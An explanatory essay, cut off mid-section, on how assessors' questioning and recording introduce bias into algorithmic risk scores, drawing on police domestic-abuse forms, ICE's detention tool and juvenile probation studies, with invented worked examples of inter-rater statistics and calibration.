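# How bias enters algorithmic risk scores through the people who supply the answers

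## Scoring tools and the people who fill them in

Courts, police forces, welfare offices and child protection agencies use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to do harm or come to harm. A clerk or computer calculates the score from recorded facts about the person, using a fixed procedure. Many of those facts were recorded only because an official asked somebody a question and wrote down an answer. If the official treats people from one group differently when asking the question or recording the answer, the recorded answers can differ between groups even when the underlying facts are the same. This is input bias, and it can affect the score even when the formula is the same for everyone.

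Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, describe a British police officer asking a woman a list of yes/no questions about a man's behaviour towards her while a researcher observed. When the officer asked whether the man tried to control everything she did, she didn't answer yes or no. She said he was "very old fashioned" and had to get his way or there would be trouble, so she would "do what he wants to keep the peace". The officer put down "no", and anyone who later counts the answers on that form will count it as a "no". Nobody can tell from a single visit whether he would have written the same if a different woman had said those words.

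### What a scoring tool is

A scoring tool is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a risk score or category. Each question or rating on it is an item. The simplest kind is a points checklist, in which each "yes" adds a set number of points and the total places the person in a band such as low, medium or high. For a statistical model, the builder uses data on past cases to set each item's weight. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* counts even these as basic forms of AI, though most are far simpler than modern neural networks. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, found that the great majority of criminal justice tools used regression, a standard technique for estimating how strongly each item is associated with the outcome.

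The inputs to a risk score come from official records (age, past convictions), interviews, and the assessor's own ratings, such as how cooperative somebody seems. The assessor is the official or professional who gathers the information and fills in the items, and the interviewee is the person who answers the questions. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, most American criminal justice tools combine records with a questionnaire that an official, such as a pretrial officer or prison social worker, administers. A few use records alone.

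Barabas and colleagues trace how the tools came to rely on interviews. The tools of the 1920s were structured clinical judgements, which critics had dismissed as subjective and inaccurate by the 1970s. Their replacements were based largely on age and criminal history, which an assessor can copy from a file. From the 1980s reformers wanted tools that would also help to plan treatment, so designers added factors that a programme might change, such as employment and drug use, and later traits such as self-esteem. These items often predicted reoffending less well than the old ones. They are also much harder to find in a court file, so a reform meant to help offenders made the scores depend on the interviewer again.

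The word "respondent", common in writing on this subject, can mean either the assessor, who responds to the form, or the interviewee, who responds to the assessor. In the interview transcripts that Myhill and colleagues print, "Respondent" is the police officer, because the researcher is asking the questions. The consequences of a changed answer also depend on whether the interviewee is the person whose future conduct is in question. A victim whose "yes" becomes a "no" may lose protection, while an offender whose "no" becomes a "yes" may get closer supervision or a longer stay in custody.

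### From the question to the tick

Discretion at intake is the assessor's freedom to decide what to ask, how to ask it, whom to believe and what to record before any score exists. An override comes later, when somebody sees the score and decides to depart from it. Standard forms limit discretion at intake but don't eliminate it. Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull (2009), in *Negotiated Risk*, drew that conclusion from 71 interviews with criminal justice professionals, some of whom used their discretion to soften what they saw as discriminatory effects of the tools. Discretion can therefore reduce bias as well as introduce it. In Britain, the National Police Chiefs' Council, in *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, expects officers to keep some discretion by using such tools alongside their own judgement and observation.

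Myhill and colleagues did about 580 hours of fieldwork across six police forces. Their work is unusually good evidence of how officers fill in the forms in practice, because the researchers heard the answers and could compare them with the forms. They chose to focus on shortcomings, but they also saw officers do the job thoroughly.

An assessor starts by choosing what to ask. One officer with five years' service described picking out the "most pertinent questions" from memory. Another felt like a "complete idiot" asking about sex and pets after what he took to be a normal argument, and the observer thought he left those questions out. Skipping a question is sometimes sensible, such as one about pregnancy after a fight between two brothers. But when an officer skips the question on sexual abuse because the case looks minor, that first impression partly determines the result of the assessment.

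The way officers word the questions can also bias the answers. One item covered money troubles, including whether the victim depended on the abuser for money. An officer reworded it as "Is he having money problems, like is he skint?", which left out her dependence on him. Another officer asked, "he doesn't control you, does he?", and a frightened or tired person will find it easiest to agree that he doesn't.

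After the reply, the assessor can probe or move on. Probing is probably often a safeguard, since people who live with abuse tend to play it down. But it can also become a way to dismiss an answer. The officer who wrote "no" on control then asked the same woman about strangulation, and she said yes. He asked whether the man had just grabbed her or had squeezed tightly. She said it was gripping and squeezing, and he again recorded "no".

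An assessor's answers depend partly on whether they believe the person they are interviewing. Officers in several forces told the researchers that they could tell "genuine" victims from people having an argument, and one described a woman's string of "yes" answers as "point scoring". Assessors cannot avoid judging credibility altogether. If an interviewee denies drug use but has a positive test on file, the probation officer has to decide which to go by. The form rarely settles how much doubt is reasonable, or whether everyone should be doubted equally.

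The assessor must next code the reply by choosing one of the boxes. One officer said that he recorded only what he judged a "definite yes". Yet he ticked "yes" for threats to kill while noting that the victim did not believe the threats, and "no" for controlling behaviour although he had written in his notes that she said yes, he "keeps tabs on me". Recording a victim's literal answer can also misrepresent her situation. A different victim said "no" to a question about stalking because its wording included "constantly", and her former partner's behaviour was not constant. The officer recorded "no", although elsewhere in the interview she described at least two worrying episodes.

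Finally, unasked questions may be recorded as "no". One officer who asked only some of the questions admitted that this would probably happen, and that it was "almost guessing their answer". Unpublished work by Hohl, which Myhill and colleagues cite, suggests that "no" is a bad guess, because forms with many missing or withheld answers resembled forms with many "yes" answers more than those with many "no" answers. The College of Policing's *Risk and vulnerability* guidance lets professionals judge a victim to be at high risk even if she has answered few questions or none, but a checklist that only adds up ticks does not allow for that judgement.

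### Unconscious bias and its neighbours

None of these episodes requires prejudice against a group. Showing prejudice, rather than just discretion, requires evidence that the interviewee's race, sex or other group membership changed what the assessor did. In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022) call such an effect unconscious bias only if a cue to group membership altered the person's behaviour and the person was unaware that it had. They treat bias as something people do, rather than something they have inside them. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the behaviour is both the evidence for the bias and the thing the bias is meant to explain.

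Two mechanisms of bias closely fit the steps of an assessment. In biased interpretation, people read the same information differently depending on whom it concerns. In an experiment by Hugenberg and Bodenhausen, participants saw more hostility in a neutral face when it was Black than when it was white. An assessor who must rate somebody's attitude does much the same task. In biased weighting, people change how much a fact counts. Norton, Vandello and Darley asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for a job. Participants tended to prefer the man whether he had more experience and less education or the reverse, and each time they gave his advantage as the reason. An assessor deciding between an interviewee's word and the file could shift the weight given to each in the same way. Both mechanisms are well established, but Gawronski and colleagues caution that there is still little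 evidence that either operates unconsciously.

Open prejudice differs in that the assessor is aware of it. An officer told the researchers in Britain that victims sometimes say "yes" to everything to get the man into worse trouble, and added, "a woman scorned". The remark repeats a stereotype about women, but the field notes do not show that it changed any answer on a form.

Manipulation is deliberate when the assessor means to distort the record, and the motive may have nothing to do with anyone's group. When the control room insisted on a form for an incident that one officer did not regard as domestic, he would fill it in without calling the victim back and try to make it look low-risk, "just to prove my point". Barabas and colleagues cite research on administrators who adjust scores to fit what they already believe about an offender. Those administrators could well be motivated by prejudice,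 but they would still know that they had distorted the answers.

Staff can also be inconsistent in how they judge risk. For *A risky business*, Thornton asked groups of probation staff in six places to discuss constructed cases. Their judgements varied with their interpretation of the risk factors, local practice, the influence of middle managers, and their faith in the tools. Such differences can be large without affecting one group of assessed people more than another.

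A direct test for unconscious bias in assessors would be useful, and psychologists have tried to build tests of this kind. The best known, the Implicit Association Test, compares how quickly people sort words and faces when, for example, Black faces share a key with pleasant words and when they share one with unpleasant words. Researchers dispute how well such implicit measures predict behaviour. Gawronski and colleagues review several meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), all of which found a small link with behaviour. They also doubt that the tests capture anything unconscious, because people guessed their own results fairly well when asked, with a median correlation of about 0.65 between guess and score.

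*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) reports a joint study of 2,114 white Americans by researchers who disagreed about the evidence. Participants' stated attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour in the laboratory, and implicit measures explained a further 2.5% or so. The researchers accept that this can be read hopefully or gloomily, and they want studies in organisations that hold people accountable for their decisions, which is closer to where assessors work. Until those studies exist, an assessor's result on an implicit test is weak evidence about how that assessor fills in forms.

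### Measuring whether assessors agree

Disagreement between assessors is easier to measure. Inter-rater reliability is how far different assessors give the same case the same score. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups of scores. For inter-rater reliability the groups are cases. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give the general form:

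ICC = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + error variance)

The error variance includes any variation the assessors introduce. Suppose two assessors each score the same two cases, A and B, out of ten.

| Pattern | Assessor 1 (A, B) | Assessor 2 (A, B) | ICC grouped by case | ICC grouped by assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors agree | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Assessor 2 is harsher | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
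| Only the assessor matters | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the averages for the two cases are 3 and 7, which have a variance of 8. The assessors' averages are 4 and 6, with a variance of 2. The ICC is therefore 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.8, when scores are grouped by case, and 2 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.2, when they are grouped by assessor. Real data also contain random error, so the two figures need not add up to 1. The ICC should be high for cases and low for assessors, because scores should depend on the person assessed rather than on who filled in the form.

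Some published figures overstate how closely assessors agree. Ten Hove and colleagues distinguish an ICC for agreement, like the one above, from an ICC for consistency, which leaves out differences in how harsh the assessors are overall. The middle row would have a perfect consistency ICC of 1. Yet if the cutoff for "high risk" were 7, one assessor would rate case B high risk and the other would not.

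Grouping by case needs a study in which several assessors score the same people, whereas grouping by assessor needs only ordinary records, provided that each assessor has handled many cases. Myhill and colleagues grouped by officer and got 0.17 for the number of "yes" answers on a form. This is a large officer effect, though the same value would indicate very poor agreement if the grouping were by case. They count anything from 0.10 upwards as large, and most research on survey interviewers finds effects between 0.015 and 0.032. Some of the 0.17 could still come from differences in the cases, if certain officers serve rougher districts or see more serious cases.

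Neither grouping detects a prejudice that the assessors share. Suppose A and B have identical histories and answers but belong to different groups, and both assessors give A a 2 and B an 8 solely because of their groups. These scores match the top row of the table, which shows perfect reliability and no assessor effect.

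## How biased answers differ from a biased model

A score can treat two groups differently because of what assessors wrote down, or because of what the builder did with it. It helps to write the process as two steps:

X′ = g(X, assessor, group)

S = f(X′)

X is the truth about a person on every item of the tool, such as whether a partner has threatened them or whether they have a steady job. X′ is what the form contains after the assessor has asked the questions and ticked the boxes, and g is everything that turns X into X′. The tool applies its fixed procedure, f, to X′ to produce the score, S, so X affects S only through X′.

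Input bias lies in g, meaning that people with the same X get, on average, a different X′ depending on their group. Design bias lies in f, or in the outcome that the builder used to construct it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a case of design bias in which a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants scores everybody on zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. Every zip code on file is correct, so there is no input bias, yet the bank refuses creditworthy Black applicants who live where defaults are common. If Black and white residents of each zip code default at similar rates, the scores are also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score default equally often in every group.

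The assessor appears in g separately from the group because assessors can differ without favouring anybody. Those differences can still produce a difference between groups. Suppose a harsh officer covers a district where most people belong to group A, and a lenient officer covers one where most belong to group B. Each officer treats everyone alike, but the same facts produce more "yes" ticks for A than for B. This is input bias without prejudice, and comparing the two groups' forms would not distinguish it from bias caused by prejudice.

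Design bias comes from a few people, such as the vendor's statisticians or the managers who decide where "high risk" begins. Their choices apply to everyone the tool scores until someone changes them. Input bias comes from thousands of separate interviews, so it can vary between offices, between assessors in the same office, and over time in a single assessor. Designs can also vary by place if each county sets its own cut-offs, but those differences are written down.

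Anyone who has the code can look for design bias by entering invented people who differ in one respect and comparing their scores. With a points checklist, reading the form is enough. A badly chosen training outcome is harder to spot because it may appear only in the technical documentation. Reading the code doesn't reveal input bias, since a wrong tick looks the same as a right one. Finding it takes observation, repeat interviews or experiments. People who receive a score can seldom check for either kind of bias. Barabas and colleagues note that American defendants get their final scores but are typically not entitled to the calculations or the input data.

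It is also easier to hold somebody accountable for a design, because there is usually a document, a date and an office that approved it. Blame for a pattern of answers is spread over many officials, each of whom can defend each of their own. American constitutional law adds a difficulty because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, it forbids government agents to act with a "discriminatory purpose", which is hard to prove against an officer who never noticed treating anyone differently. Some statutes, mainly on housing and employment, also cover practices that harm a protected group without justification, regardless of intent.

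Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 policies that require or recommend a human check on algorithmic decisions, and argues that these policies let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green is writing about officials who review a finished score, but the argument applies at least as well to officials who supply the answers, because a vendor can always blame a bad score on those answers.

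### A worked example

An invented example shows how much input bias a routine audit can miss. A tool has six yes/no items, and four or more "yes" answers put a person in the high-risk category. Two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people and are identical in every respect. In each group, half the people have five clear "yes" answers, and 50% of them reoffend. The other half have three clear "yes" answers and two ambiguous items, and 20% of them reoffend. An item is ambiguous when an honest assessor could tick either box, as when somebody answers "not really, just weekends" to a question about heavy drinking. Assessors tick an ambiguous item "yes" 40% of the time for group A and 20% for group B.

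Everyone in the higher-risk half reaches the cut-off. A lower-risk person reaches it if the assessor ticks "yes" on at least one of the two ambiguous items. If the two answers are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% in group A and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% in group B.

| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk people labelled high risk | 500 | 500 |
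| Lower-risk people labelled high risk | 320 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 820 (82%) | 680 (68%) |
| Labelled people who reoffend | 314 (38% of 820) | 286 (42% of 680) |
| People who do not reoffend | 650 | 650 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 506 (78% of 650) | 394 (61% of 650) |

The assessors' habit puts 140 extra lower-risk people from group A in the high-risk category. No single tick is clearly wrong, because the bias exists only in the difference between 40% and 20%.

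An auditor who checks calibration will find little difference between the groups. Labelled people reoffend at 38% in group A and 42% in group B. The gap is small because the 500 higher-risk people dominate both categories and dilute the effect of the others. An agency would need about 1,300 labelled people in each group to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing a gap of that size from noise with the usual statistical test. Comparing people with the same number of ticks also reveals little. Those with three or four ticks reoffend at 20% in both groups, and only those with five differ, at 46% in group A and 49% in group B.

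A second bias, in the records of reoffending, can also close the gap and so hide the first bias. Suppose the police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so that recorded reoffending among its lower-risk half is 30% although the true figure is still 20%. Group A now has 250 + 96 = 346 recorded reoffenders among its 820 labelled people, which is 42%, the same as in group B. Among people whom the tool did not label, recorded reoffending is 30% in group A and 20% in group B, so an auditor could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tool was too lenient towards group A.

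The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who were labelled high risk, does differ widely between the groups, at 78% against 61%. But this gap is poor evidence of bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that false positive rates normally differ when groups differ in their true risk, even if the tool applies the same standard to everybody. This point is central to the long dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use. The same effect appears here if assessors tick ambiguous items 20% of the time for everyone, and three quarters of group A, instead of half, belong to the higher-risk kind. Group A's false positive rate is again 78%, and the tool labels 84% of the group high risk, with no bias from assessors.

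The reoffending rate among labelled people in group A distinguishes these two explanations. It is 38% if assessors are biased and 47% if the group really has more higher-risk people. Unfortunately, uneven policing distorts this rate.

### Correcting answers and correcting outcomes

Machine-learning researchers call the recorded answers "features" and the outcome a model is trained to predict the "label". Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that biased features are much easier to correct than biased labels. They imagine a Black and a white defendant who have sold drugs equally often. The Black defendant is likely to have more drug arrests, so a model that counts arrests will wrongly rate him as riskier. But if the builder has accurate data on who reoffended, those data will show that a given number of drug arrests predicts less reoffending among Black defendants. The builder can then include race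 in the model, or fit a separate model for each group, so that each arrest adds less to a Black defendant's score.

Accurate outcomes can be used to check the features. When the outcomes are wrong, there is usually nothing to check them against, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. Sometimes a builder can choose a better outcome to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that arrests for violent crime show much less racial distortion than arrests for drugs. Similarly, a lender who wants to predict missed payments can observe them directly.

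The invented example partly supports them. With accurate outcomes and group membership, the model would estimate a 20% risk for anybody with three or four ticks. For five ticks, it would estimate 46% in group A and 49% in group B. Most of the harm disappears, because one stray "yes" no longer matters. But 80 lower-risk people in group A have two stray ticks, compared with 20 in group B, and their recorded answers look the same as those of higher-risk people. The 80 in group A get 46% when they should get 20%. The correction makes the group's average right but doesn't recover what the assessor failed to record about each person.

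If the recorded outcome is biased as well, adding group membership can make the risk scores less accurate. Under heavier policing, a model that includes the group gives people in A with three ticks a risk of 30%, while a model that leaves it out gives them 24%, which is closer to the true 20%. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version of this. Under fairly mild conditions, a builder should leave out a feature if, among people alike on the other features, it is associated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

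Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use neighbourhood as an example. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record. That person is therefore probably less likely to offend in future, but is more likely to be arrested, so a model trained on arrests will rank the two people's risk of offending in the wrong order. Whether this happens depends on how strongly neighbourhood affects offending, which the model's builder usually cannot observe. When the researchers simulated unrecorded offending for 25,918 real felony cases, the choice of features depended on what they assumed about that effect.

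*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. People who see doctors less often are less likely to get a diagnosis. Although the model included race and ethnicity, it underestimated the risk for every group when researchers also counted diabetes found by a blood test, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

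So the claim that features are easier to fix depends on accurate outcomes and on the builder being allowed to use group membership. American courts closely scrutinize government decisions based explicitly on race or sex, though Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women. In the invented example, a ban would reduce accuracy only slightly, because a model that ignores the group gives everyone with five ticks 47%, instead of 46% for one group and 49% for the other. It would reduce accuracy far more in a case like the drug arrests, if the same record stands for very different conduct in the two groups.

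Even where the law permits the correction, making it requires knowing which group each person belongs to. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of more than five million American primary-care patients and found that information on race often arrived late, more often for some groups than others. Standard methods of guessing the missing entries did little to improve estimates of the disparities between groups.

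The correction works even less well when assessors differ, as the British police officers in the previous section did. Suppose that half of the assessors tick ambiguous items 20% of the time for group A, just as they do for group B, and half tick them 60% of the time for group A. The average for group A is still 40%. For someone in group A, five ticks from an even-handed assessor mean a 49% risk of reoffending, and five ticks from a harsh one mean 42%. A model that includes the group but not the assessor gives everyone in group A with five ticks a score of 45%, which is still too high for the people whom harsh assessors interviewed and too low for the others. A builder could add the assessor's identity to the model, but many assessors will have handled too few cases from each group for this to help, and new recruits will have handled none.

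Bias can also change after the builder has fitted the model. If an agency retrains its staff and the 40% falls to 20%, five ticks in group A will mean 49%, but the old model will still give 46%. If assessors hear that the tool discounts their ticks and start ticking more freely to compensate, the error will be in the opposite direction. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that officials may adjust their behaviour to a tool, and that a tool may become less accurate unless somebody keeps updating it. When answers depend on people's judgement, this seems to me a serious limit on their argument, because an office can change its habits in a week, while the outcomes needed to detect the change take years to arrive.

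Errors in features, such as people's answers, can be harder to handle than errors in outcome labels when a builder imposes a fairness rule instead of re-estimating risk for each group. One such rule requires the tool to approve the same share of each group, and the builder sets the cut-offs to satisfy it. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses three fairness rules applied to faulty data. The equal-shares rule held up under both kinds of label error studied, but none of the three held up in general when the errors were in one group's features. Features are therefore easier to fix than labels only when the builder has good outcome data and uses them to re-estimate what each answer means.

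### Records that are fuller for some groups

An answer can also be missing. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) studied what they call differential feature under-reporting, in which people who deal with a system more often have more complete records in it. According to Gosciak and colleagues' summary of the work, this under-reporting tends to make disparities worse, and the three researchers propose ways to reduce the effect.

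In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people each include 30 drug users. One group relies on public clinics, and the agency's files show 27 of its 30 users. The other pays for private treatment, and the files show only 9. If the tool counts a blank as "no", the first group will score higher, although drug use is equally common in both. A "no" is also less reliable in the second group, where 21 of the 91 people marked "no" use drugs (23%), compared with 3 of 73 (4%) in the first. A model with good outcome data and group membership could adjust for this difference on average, but it could not identify the 21 drug users wrongly marked "no".

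An assessor can produce the same pattern by asking one group a question and not asking another. The two causes need different remedies, because better interviewing will not provide access to a private clinic's records.

### The immigration detention tool

A 2017 software change by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shows how a design choice can affect a tool's output regardless of what officers enter. ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since 2013 to help decide whether to detain people during their deportation cases. The tool rates each person's risk to public safety and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It originally turned each combination of ratings into one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain with the option of bond, refer to a supervisor, or release. An officer and then a supervisor can depart from the recommendation.

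Input bias can enter through many answers, since an officer may have to ask up to 178 questions, according to Vice. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that most of the information on flight risk comes from the intake interview. Officers must also look for "special vulnerabilities", such as pregnancy, mental illness or a history of torture. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that officers recorded one in only 6% of 454,891 cases, which Koulish and Evans consider far too low given how many of the detainees were women or had come from violent parts of Central America. Recording them mattered because people with a recorded vulnerability were 22 percentage points more likely to be released. The figures suggest under-recording, but they do not show whether officers overlooked some groups more than others.

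On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The tool had already stopped recommending bond in 2015, according to scoring rules obtained by Evans and Koulish (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020), although an ICE spokesman told Vice in 2018 that it could still do so. After the 2017 change, even if an officer recorded a spotless history, a settled family and a permanent address, the best possible result was a referral to a supervisor.

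In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. The share of people released, including on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Before the change, officers overrode the tool's release recommendations more than half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and they kept following detention recommendations afterward. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release.

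Because the change was sudden, it is strong evidence that the software altered what officers did. The data contained no information on race or nationality, so the change is not evidence of a difference between groups. Hausman also could not separate the effect of removing "release" from that of changes ICE made to the flight-risk scores.

The case fits the earlier comparison of the two kinds of bias fairly well. The cause was a decision at headquarters, which the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged. It told reporters that it had made the change to follow a presidential order, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). But only people who could get the code could see the design. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* objected that ICE had not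 made the changes public, and Evans and Koulish needed information requests and a federal lawsuit to obtain the scoring rules.

Responsibility was less clear than it looked on paper. The ICE spokesman told Vice that deportation officers always make the final decision, which shifts blame in the way Green describes. Opponents could still challenge the policy as a whole without proving what any particular officer thought. The Intercept (2020) reported on a lawsuit over a "no-release policy" in New York, in which the plaintiffs argued that the share of people released should have risen after 2017 if officers had really been judging each case by the agency's own criteria.

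### Whether the two can be separated

Critics doubt that input and design can be separated as cleanly as they are in two equations. Designers choose which items to include, and so decide how much of the score will depend on judgement. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) puts both in one category, "measurement bias", which covers choosing features and labels as well as collecting them.

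ICE's tool is good evidence for the critics. From 2015, suspected gang affiliation was worth nine points, enough for a high public-safety risk and a recommendation to detain without bond. Officers could base the finding on a tattoo or the word of an untested informant. Evans and Koulish describe a training example about a man who had been close to a gang in his teens but had since distanced himself to support his siblings. The manual told officers to count him as affiliated. An officer who is quicker to see a gang tattoo on a Salvadoran than on a Canadian introduces input bias, but the designers decided that this one answer would outweigh everything else on the form.

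Officers also influenced the tool's design. In the tool's first year, Vice reports, ICE staff overrode nearly 22% of its recommendations. Headquarters changed the scoring in 2014, partly to bring it closer to the decisions supervisors were already making, and the override rate fell to 7.6%. One change raised drug possession from low to medium severity. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the new scores on whom supervisors had chosen to detain, not on evidence that people released as low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. Officers in New York had also begun to reject the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before headquarters removed "release".

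These cases show that one kind of bias can cause or magnify the other, but the distinction is still useful. An agency can isolate the effect of f by running last year's forms through a different formula and seeing how the scores change. It can isolate much of the effect of g by having several assessors fill in the form from the same recorded interview, varying only the interviewee's apparent group.

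In general, nobody can divide the blame into shares. In the invented example, the assessors' habit creates a gap of 14 percentage points between the groups when four ticks count as high risk. If the builder had set the cut-off at five, the tool would have labelled 58% of group A and 52% of group B as high risk, a gap of 6 points, and would still have identified every higher-risk person. Even-handed assessors would have left no gap at either cut-off, so the assessors caused all 14 points, even though the builder could have prevented 8 of them.

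## Youth probation in Washington State, and experiments on assessors

When a court convicts a teenager, a probation officer often writes a report on why the young person offended, how likely another offence is and what the sentence should be. Bridges and Steen (1998), in *Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders*, studied 233 such reports from three counties in Washington State, on cases that juvenile courts processed in 1990 and 1991. The officers wrote in prose, without set items or a score, but they made the same judgements that many scoring tools now require.

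### Character or circumstances

Bridges and Steen looked at the attributions, or causal explanations, that officers gave for each youth's crime. An internal cause lies in the youth's character or attitude, such as indifference to the victim. An external cause lies in the youth's surroundings, such as a violent home or friends who steal. Beckman and Rodriguez (2021) explain in *Race, Ethnicity, and Official Perceptions in the Juvenile Justice System* that officials who see an internal cause tend to think the offender more to blame, harder to treat and more likely to reoffend. An external cause looks more temporary.

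The officers explained crimes by white and minority youths very differently. They more often attributed Black youths' crimes to character and attitudes, and white youths' crimes to circumstances. These explanations contributed significantly to the officers' assessments of the risk of reoffending and to the sentences they recommended, even after Bridges and Steen adjusted for legally relevant features of the case and the offender. The ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, says that the officers' descriptions led to more severe punishment for Black youths. That claim goes further than the study, which measured what officers recommended, not what judges decided.

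The argument has the form of a chain, which two equations make easier to see:

attribution = a × race + other factors

assessed risk = b × attribution + c × race + other factors

Here a is the effect of race on how often officers blame a youth's character, and b is the effect of blaming character on the assessed risk. The effect of race that passes through the explanation is a × b, and c is the rest of race's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers blame character in 60% of reports on Black youths and 40% of reports on comparable white youths, and that doing so adds one point to a ten-point risk rating. Then a is 0.2, b is 1, and Black youths' ratings are 0.2 points higher on average by this route. That small average amounts to one Black youth in five getting a whole extra point.

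To score an item on attitude or remorse, an assessor has to make an internal attribution, which the tool converts into a fixed number of points. If a boy shrugs when the officer mentions his victim, the officer has to decide whether he is callous, frightened or embarrassed, and the form records only that decision. Many youth tools also give points for family problems and delinquent friends, so an officer who blames a white boy's home may raise his score too. In a narrative report, that explanation probably counts in his favour. We therefore can't infer from the Washington pattern which group would score higher on a particular tool, because that depends on how many points the designers gave to each kind of cause.

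Officers' judgements of remorse carry some information. *Can probation officers identify remorse among male adolescent offenders* (Frick, Steinberg and Cauffman, 2017) compared officers' ratings of 325 first-time offenders with the youths' self-reports. The ratings were associated with self-reported callous and unemotional traits and with arrest for a violent offence, but not with age, intelligence or family income and status. This is a reason to be careful about deleting items about remorse. But even if the ratings are informative within each group, officers can still rate one group more harshly than another.

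### What the reports cannot settle

An officer who interviews a youth learns things that never reach the case file, and Bridges and Steen could adjust only for what the files recorded. Unlike researchers who sat in on British police interviews, they also could not compare what a youth said with what the officer wrote. If Black youths in these counties showed less remorse in interviews, perhaps because they had less reason to trust the officer, some officers may have been reporting accurately what they saw.

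The order of events is also uncertain, because the explanation, the risk assessment and the recommendation all appear in one document by one author. An officer who had already decided that a boy belonged in custody might have described his character to fit that decision. Or a general dislike of the boy might have led to both the harsh description and the high risk rating. In either case, b would be positive even though the explanation had no effect. An experiment that randomly assigned the youth's race would not solve this problem, because it would not randomly assign the explanation.

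There is some experimental evidence that descriptions of a youth can influence recommendations. *Impact of report framing on juvenile probation officers' decision making*, from Palo Alto University, describes a 2019 experiment that varied whether reports from community-based service providers described a youth in positive or negative terms. Negative wording made juvenile probation officers see the youth as less compliant and made them more willing to recommend sanctions or the end of probation. However, these officers were reading someone else's descriptions, unlike the officers in Washington, who were reading their own.

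Bridges and Steen's sample also consists mainly of youths whose cases had reached sentencing. If prosecutors had already let more white youths off with a warning, the white youths who remained would have been the more serious cases, which would skew the comparison. Beckman and Rodriguez looked at an earlier decision, whether to divert a youth from formal court proceedings. They chose it partly because the law constrains it less, which leaves more room for an official's impressions.

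Most research in this field, Beckman and Rodriguez point out, never measures attributions. Researchers control for everything they can, find that race still matters, and assume that stereotypes explain the rest. Beckman and Rodriguez instead coded officials' perceptions from 285 juvenile probation files in three Arizona counties. Officials were more likely to link youths of colour than white youths to negative internal causes, and youths described this way were less likely to get diversion. The study also tested the pattern for Latino and Native American youths, whom the Washington study had not examined separately. The pattern's recurrence in another state and at another stage of the process is encouraging, but both studies rely on what officials wrote, so the second cannot fill the gap left by the first.

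Research on what happens to youths once they are on probation is less consistent with a general bias. Palo Alto University's *No racial bias in response to juvenile probation violations* summarises work at two sites, one of them a city in Washington, on how closely officers monitored youths and how judges responded when youths broke the rules. The researchers found some regional differences but no systematic discrimination against any one racial or ethnic group. Models for Change's *Are Minority Youths Treated Differently in Juvenile Probation?* (2011) also reports no systematic pattern across three sites, and suggests constraints on decision-makers as one explanation.

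That explanation is plausible, because an officer has less to interpret in a missed appointment or a failed drug test than in a boy's reasons for robbing a shop. If it is right, we would expect more racial bias in items on attitude than in items on attendance, even when the same officer fills in both. None of these studies compares the two kinds of judgement by the same officers, so they do not test that prediction.

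### Priming officers with words about race

An experiment can hold the case constant, which a study of real files cannot do. Graham and Lowery (2004), in *Priming Unconscious Racial Stereotypes About Adolescent Offenders*, ran one experiment with police officers and one with juvenile probation officers. They used subliminal priming, in which words flash on a computer screen too fast to read consciously. Some officers got words associated with Black Americans, such as "ghetto", "homeboy" and "dreadlocks", according to Stanford GSB (2008), the business school where Lowery works. The others got words unrelated to race.

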